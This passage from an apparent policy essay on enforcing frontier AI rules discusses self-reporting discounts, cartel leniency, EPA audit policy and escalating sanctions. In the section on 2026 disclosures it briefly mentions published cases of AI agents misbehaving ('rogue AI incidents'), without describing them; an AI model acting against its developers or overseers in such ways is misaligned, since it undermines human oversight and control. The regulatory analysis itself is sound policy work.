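Raising penalties can discourage developers from reporting violations they discover if reporting brings the full penalty. If the regulator would find and punish an unreported violation 25 percent of the time, a developer that stays silent pays, on average, a quarter of what it would pay by reporting. Silence saves it an average of $75 million when the penalty is $100 million, and $1.5 billion when the penalty is $2 billion. If a legislature raises penalties without offering a discount for self-reporting, the regulator is therefore likely to receive fewer reports.

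### How large the discount should be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes that violators who report themselves should pay a penalty equal to or slightly below the average penalty they would face by staying silent. With a 25 percent chance of punishment and a $2.4 billion penalty, silence costs $600 million on average. If the regulator offered to settle for $590 million, a developer that had already broken the rule would save $10 million on average by reporting. A developer still deciding whether to break the rule would compare its gain with $590 million instead of $600 million, so deterrence would hardly change.

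The regulator saves money because it need not investigate developers that confess, and those developers avoid the risk of a much larger penalty. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report can help limit the damage, as with a toxic spill. This may be the main benefit for frontier AI, because a regulator that learns of an unreviewed model in the first week can still stop it.

In this example the discount is about 75 percent, but it should be smaller once the regulator has evidence. If an investigation has raised the chance of punishment to 80 percent, a discount of slightly over 20 percent is enough. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to persuade violators to come forward.

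Developers that know they have hidden a violation well are the hardest to persuade to confess, and a discount large enough to persuade them would encourage new violations. A hypothetical developer with only a 5 percent chance of punishment expects to lose $120 million by staying silent, so it will refuse to settle for $590 million. The regulator could lower the settlement to $110 million, but then the developer could take its $500 million gain, confess the next day and keep $390 million.

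Accidental violations are easier to deal with than deliberate ones, because a developer that breaks a rule by mistake may have gained nothing from it. The regulator can set a very low fine for accidents that are reported promptly without making deliberate violations profitable, as long as it can tell the two apart and takes back any gain.

### Confessions by cartels and polluters

Cartels are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has offered a cartel member immunity from government penalties if it is the first to report the cartel and cooperates fully. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed 20 years of American cases and found results consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. The number of cartels discovered jumped after the immunity policy changed in 1993, then fell back to its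 earlier level (Lapenta, 2023, *The future of leniency programmes*). Miller interprets the fall as a sign that fewer cartels were forming, which is plausible, but the data include only discovered cartels.

Lapenta, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that applications for leniency, in which companies confess to taking part in a cartel, fell by 58 percent in its member countries between 2015 and 2021. Deterrence may explain part of the decline, but Lapenta doubts that it explains all of it. Immunity from fines does not stop customers from suing for damages, and a company that confesses is an easy target. Authorities that receive many confessions may also move staff away from their own investigations, which leaves the remaining cartels with less to fear.

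An AI regulator could make both mistakes. It might offer a large penalty discount for self-reporting that is worth little to developers because lawsuits follow every report, or cut its inspection teams because reports keep arriving. It would also lack one advantage that cartel authorities have, which is that each cartel member worries another will confess first and get immunity. A developer that cheats alone has no partner who might confess. The regulator could create some of that worry by offering immunity to the first employee or certifier to reveal a joint violation.

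Pollution is a closer comparison, because a polluter often acts alone. Under a 1995 EPA policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and fixes it. The agency can still take back what the company saved by violating. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their environmental performance. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the typical self-reported violation was minor and often involved paperwork. An AI regulator may therefore receive many self-reports of late forms and disabled filters but few of faked safety tests.

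### The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The total is poor evidence that OpenAI is less safe than a rival that has published nothing, because a company that looks harder finds more cases. It is also incomplete evidence about OpenAI itself, because the company could decide what to look for and how to describe what it found.

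No certification rule applied to these cases, but a future law could easily discourage similar disclosures. Suppose it imposed a $10 million fine for each incident, and outsiders would discover one in ten of those a developer didn't report. Publishing all 19 would cost $190 million, while staying silent would cost $19 million on average. If the fine for a reported incident were just under $1 million, reporting would be slightly cheaper than staying silent.

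Developers that disclose incidents risk investigation as well as fines. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly described their models' misbehaviour and now face possible formal proceedings in the EU. The European Commission would be negligent to ignore these disclosures, but if it investigates only the developers that disclose incidents, their rivals will learn to keep quiet. The Commission could reduce this effect by asking every frontier developer the same questions and looking most closely at the logs of those that report no incidents.

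The discount should also depend on how quickly the developer reports. A report made about three months after the incident, as with the Medicare breach, should earn a smaller reduction than one made within days. Shrinking the discount with every week after the incident would give developers a reason to watch their models more closely, which a deadline that starts at discovery does not.

### Starting with persuasion

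Regulators can also be lenient with violators they catch themselves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends that regulators start with persuasion and become harsher only when a company fails to cooperate. It arranges sanctions in a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with persuasion, and fewer reach each higher level: a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent revocation.

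Persuasion takes few resources, and many companies break rules through carelessness or confusion and will correct the problem when someone points it out. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that treating such companies as criminals from the start makes them resentful and less willing to share information. Persuasion still needs a credible threat behind it, because a company has little reason to listen if it doubts the regulator will ever escalate to its harshest penalties. Mitch and colleagues include a similar escalation in their design for a government-enforced security regime, from corrective action plans through graduated penalties to suspension of operations.

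One objection to forgiving first violations is that a single frontier AI violation may do too much harm. In the earlier example, each skipped review caused $2 billion of expected harm. If six developers each received only a warning for their first skipped review, they could cause $12 billion of expected harm before any of them faced a penalty. And if one model could decide the race between developers, a developer would need to break the rules only once to win.

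A regulator can avoid much of this problem by deciding separately whether to stop the model and whether to punish the company. It would stop any unreviewed frontier model at once, even if the developer had made an honest mistake. The penalty would depend on how the violation happened. A developer that misread a rule and reported itself might only have to correct the problem, while one that hid an unapproved model would face severe penalties from the start.

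The regulator would still have to order the stop before it had all the facts, and some orders would be wrong. A court could review the order within a week or two while the model stayed offline, and the regulator could compensate the developer for a mistaken stop. At $11 million a day, a two-week stop would cost the hypothetical developer $154 million, which is small compared with the expected harm from an unreviewed release.
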